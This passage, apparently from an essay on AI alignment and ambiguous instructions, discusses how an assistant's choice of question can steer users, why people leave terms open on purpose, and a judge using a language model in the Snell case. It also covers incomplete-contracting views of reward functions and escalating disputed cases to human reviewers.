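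Suppose 70% of such users would say yes to "Shall I free up space by deleting the old files?" and 80% to "Shall I keep the old files in case you need them?" At least half would agree to both. For those users, the system's choice of question determines what happens to the files. The earlier calculation of a question's value assumed that the answer reveals something already true, so it doesn't apply to this case.

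Showing the user both results and the drawbacks of each should reduce this influence, though perhaps no presentation would remove it entirely. If there is time, the system could tell her how full the disk is, mention the lease, and let her decide on Friday.

The open-universe game represents only part of this process. In the game, she can add "archive the old files" to her goals on Thursday, but "tidied" must already have a definite S_g on Wednesday.

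### Leaving a term open and still acting

People sometimes leave a term open on purpose. Gur-Arieh and colleagues mention diplomats who draft open clauses so that states with different interests can sign, and the slogan "we are the 99%", which united protesters with grievances ranging from debt to housing. Making such a term precise can break up an agreement that depended on its vagueness.

Suppose two business partners agree to hire "the most qualified candidate", but one is thinking of productivity and the other of leadership. If an assistant ranks the candidates without asking what the partners meant, it settles the matter for them. Asking may start the argument they were avoiding, but that could still be better for everyone, including the candidates, who would otherwise be judged by a criterion nobody has stated.

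Gur-Arieh and colleagues are more concerned with who gets to settle contested terms. In *Snell*, an American insurance case, a judge used a language model to test whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". The model answered yes without qualification, but gave the opposite answer under other prompts. A judge would ordinarily compare the competing definitions and publish reasons that others could criticize or appeal. The model's answer involves no such procedure, and the same few models answer questions like this for a great many people.

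They also object to He and colleagues treating disagreement among judging models as a fault to remove by rewriting the rules. They think disagreement over a principle like "humanity's benefit" is a sign that reasonable people hold different views, and that agreement among the models might be worse because it would hide the alternatives. Their argument is conceptual and relies on illustrative cases, so it doesn't establish how often the harm occurs.

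Contracts also provide a case for leaving terms open. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, compares a reward function to a contract that doesn't cover every contingency. Real contracts have gaps because foreseeing and negotiating everything would cost too much, and law and custom fill those gaps with implied terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that AI systems will need to draw on this outside structure too. A cleaner hired to "tidy the records room" knows not to shred the leases, though no clause forbids it. However, an agent has to fill a gap before it acts, whereas a court does so after a dispute and can award damages, which may not make up for a lost file.

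An agent can't wait until every term is settled. If the assistant leaves the folder alone while people discuss the meaning of "tidied", the folder stays untidy, which satisfies no reading of the word. Sometimes a person can decide the hard cases, if someone is available. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a content-moderation process in which a model applies several paraphrases of a policy to the same post, and sends the post to human policymakers if the verdicts differ.

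When nobody is available to ask, the assistant can at least decide only what it must. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that some judges rule only on the dispute in front of them and avoid broad statements that would bind later courts. Similarly, an assistant could archive these 400 files without recording that "tidied" means "archived" from now on. But it would have to ask or guess again next time, and a user who gives the same instruction every month may well prefer an assistant that remembers.
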